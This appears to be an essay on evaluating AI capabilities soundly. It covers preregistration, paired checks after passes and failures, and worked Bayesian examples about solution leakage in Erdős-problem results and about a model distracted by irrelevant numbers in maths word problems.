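Preregistration also lets readers see how much a late change to the analysis matters. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical advice, excluded empty answers, but the researchers later scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as serious omissions. Under the registered analysis, which also averaged the scores differently, five of the six models showed significant harm from omissions and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). An empty answer doesn't help a patient, but it may not reflect the model's medical knowledge, so how to score it depends on the claim being made.

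A tester can still get around preregistration by trying many prompts on a released model and registering the one that gave the result she wanted. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 a model would wrongly label as written by AI. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next.

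Thomas and her colleagues were concerned with research that uses models as measuring instruments. In a test of ability, a prompt that works on one model but not another may have brought out a real ability in the first model, so it is better to keep the model and prompt fixed and change the test items.

### Checks in pairs

Each check on a pass has a counterpart for a failure.

| After a pass | After a failure |
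|---|---|
| Give a fresh version of the test, or search for a published answer | Inspect the question and the answer key for mistakes and ambiguity |
| Rerun the same prompt on new items, in case the tester steered the model | Try a second prompt, chosen on practice items, in case the first misled the model |
| Add an item on which the suspected shortcut gives a wrong answer | Add an item without the suspected obstacle |
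| Count all the attempts, in case someone picked out a lucky one | Allow more computation and more attempts |
| Give people the same test, in case it is easier than it looks | Give people the same test, in case they fail it too |

The tester should decide in advance how many checks to run. Otherwise an enthusiast can rerun failures until the model passes, and a critic can alter problems until it fails.

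Melanie Mitchell's talk on testing "alien" intelligences sets out six principles that cover much of this table. She wants researchers to beware of seeing human qualities in machines, run control experiments, vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study errors and publish negative results. She illustrates control experiments with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 Oscar Pfungst found that Hans could not answer when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face, which showed that Hans had been reading people's expressions.

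Mitchell also describes a long dispute about babies, in which each side found a rival explanation for the other's result. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only when helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal, which would make the failure misleading. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

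Such exchanges are "unfortunately rare" in AI evaluation, according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. An adversarial collaboration, in which both sides agree on the decisive test beforehand, would save time. For letter puzzles, Webb's group and Mitchell could agree on a version that requires no counting and on what each result would show.

Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, also recommends methods from child psychology. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), which tests Google's LaMDA model with such methods, describes two. Psychologists use unfamiliar materials to rule out past experience, and control conditions to check whether a child relies on simple associations. Both protect against misleading passes. Hu and Frank's comparison of two grammar tests protects against misleading failures,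 because it removes a demand that could hide the ability.

A well-designed test can guard against both errors. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never published, so a model can't have copied the solution or failed because the problem was unsolvable. Epoch AI reports that in the second round, 30 referees graded 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and that 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade.

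Ganhotra wants the results of such checks published with every score, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests assume, what they did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He would apply the rule to companies' internal tests too. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own "Expert-SWE" benchmark without disclosing what was in it or how it was vetted. When OpenAI audited the two SWE-bench sets, it also did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores.

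### A success: Astra and the open Erdős problems

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Suppose the claim is that Astra can, without help, solve about 3% of open problems of this calibre. The example assumes that:

- the tester starts by giving the claim a 10% chance;
- a system with the ability solves a given problem with probability *a* = 0.03;
- a system without it passes with probability *b* = 0.0001, perhaps through a flaw in the formal statement;
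- *c* is the chance that the model can copy a solution that is already in print but that the testers don't know about.

| Leak rate *c* | One success multiplies odds by | Probability after one success | Full run (2 successes, 66 failures) multiplies odds by | Probability after full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 97% | 12,100 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 28 | 76% | 107 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 30% | 2.1 | 19% |
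| 0.05 | 1.6 | 15% | 0.33 | 4% |

Even a capable system solves so few of these problems that rare leaks could account for many of the successes. After one success, the tester should think the claim more likely true than false only if *c* is below about 0.4%.

When *c* is 0.01, the full run leaves her less confident than a single success did, because it also includes 66 failures. Someone who heard only about the successes would miss this. Epoch AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI disclosed that its 722 mathematical manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Several manuscripts can also concern one result, so 722 divided by 4,000 is not a success rate.

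An earlier study suggests a value of *c* for unvetted problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recounts that Feng and colleagues used AI to screen 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website. They counted 13 as settled, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four new solutions.) If all eight were leaks, *c* would be 8/700, or about 1%. It would not be 8/13, the share of successes that came from the literature, because *c* is a share of all attempts.

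Epoch's problems should have a lower leak rate, because Bloom chose ones he considered important and specialists have given most of them a lot of attention. A search for earlier solutions can reduce *c* further. After an AI system proved Erdős problem 728, a forum user with a record of finding forgotten solutions looked for one and found nothing, though *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can rule one out. If a search would find nine existing solutions out of ten, finding nothing cuts *c* from 1% to about 0.1%. For Epoch's test, the search should include the 476,000 papers the models could consult offline.

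Astra proved problem 126 in all four attempts, and on a first look, Epoch AI judged that the four proofs contained three distinct arguments. Astra could have succeeded four times by recalling the same leaked proof, but three distinct arguments are less likely if it was copying one. A *c* of 0.001 therefore seems cautious, and it gives the claim a probability of 92%.

The result also depends on the success rate claimed. If the claim were that Astra can solve 10% of such problems rather than 3%, the full run would multiply the odds by about 8 instead of 107. Taking the 3% from Astra's own score favours the claim, so a real tester should choose the figure before the run.

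To let her judgment be scored, the tester could predict whether Astra will solve at least one of the next 50 problems that Bloom selects by the same standard. Given her 92% and the other assumptions, she should put the chance at about 74%. A common way to score a prediction is to square its error, which gives a penalty of 0.07 if Astra solves at least one problem and 0.55 if it solves none. Over many predictions, a tester who is too generous or too harsh will build up larger penalties than one whose probabilities are accurate.

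### A failure: o1-mini and the small kiwis

Asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked, o1-mini wrongly subtracted the five that were smaller than average. Suppose the claim is that o1-mini usually ignores irrelevant numbers in school maths problems. The example assumes that:

- the tester starts at 80%, because the model does well on ordinary problems;
- a system with the ability passes with probability *a* = 0.95;
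- a system without it passes with probability *b* = 0.40;
- *e* is the chance that unclear wording makes any system fail.

| Obstacle rate *e* | Failure divides odds by | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 39% |
| 0.17 | 3.2 | 56% |
| 0.34 | 2.0 | 67% |

The verdict changes when *e* is about 0.12. If unclear clauses caused the whole drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues found, *e* would be about 0.17 for o1-preview and 0.34 for GPT-4o. But those are averages over many questions, and this one seems clearer than most, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. A tester who puts *e* at 0.05 would end at 39%. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answer should judge the wording, so that the tester can't adjust *e* to suit the result.

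Testers can also prevent this problem when they write the questions. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), the researchers made sure that in problems where relatives might share money, an added sentence did not change the amount available to share, and so did not change the answer.

The extra text itself might also be an obstacle. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that adding clauses without numbers made no significant difference. Clauses that used the same number as the misleading clause, but in a context irrelevant to the calculation, lowered scores by about 5 points when the models reasoned step by step. That was about half the drop from the misleading clauses. So part of the models' difficulty comes from a stray number that no careful reader would use, which ambiguity can't explain.

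A second prompt can show whether the model recognizes what is relevant. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found that telling a Llama 2 model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently help. Having it extract the relevant text before solving the problem raised accuracy by about 10% to 12%. The model could evidently pick out relevant sentences more often than its first answers suggested.

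Scores from people would help the tester choose *a*. *A Joint Probabilistic Classification Model of Relevant and Irrelevant Sentences* (2014) cites research in which students with maths learning disabilities had particular difficulty with irrelevant information. She can't tell from this how often other students would make the kiwi mistake.

If she still can't settle on a value for *e*, she can use a new question whose extra clause is plainly irrelevant. Suppose she had assumed *e* = 0.34 and reached 67%. Because the new question has no obstacle, a pass would raise that to 83% and a failure would lower it to 14%.

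### What the procedure cannot fix

If a developer keeps its training data secret, *c* may remain a guess. The tester can still publish the value of *c* at which her verdict would change, such as the 0.4% for Astra's single success, so that readers can judge whether leaks are likely to be rarer than that.

Related items are harder to weigh because one new idea might settle several of them. Seven of Epoch's problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and three of the 68 statements are versions of one problem about colouring the plane. In the Astra example, the 66 failures together divide the odds by 7.4, which is too much if a shared obstacle, such as translating proofs into Lean, caused many of them. Successes can also share a fault. According to *From Solvers to Research*, OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts in October 2026 because all three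 relied on a construction with a sign error.

The procedure also doesn't determine people's starting odds. With *c* at 0.001, the full Astra run would take a sceptic from 1% to 52% and an enthusiast from 50% to 99%. With *c* at 0.01, they would end at 2% and 68%, further apart than they began. A tester should therefore publish the likelihood ratio separately from her own conclusion, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds.
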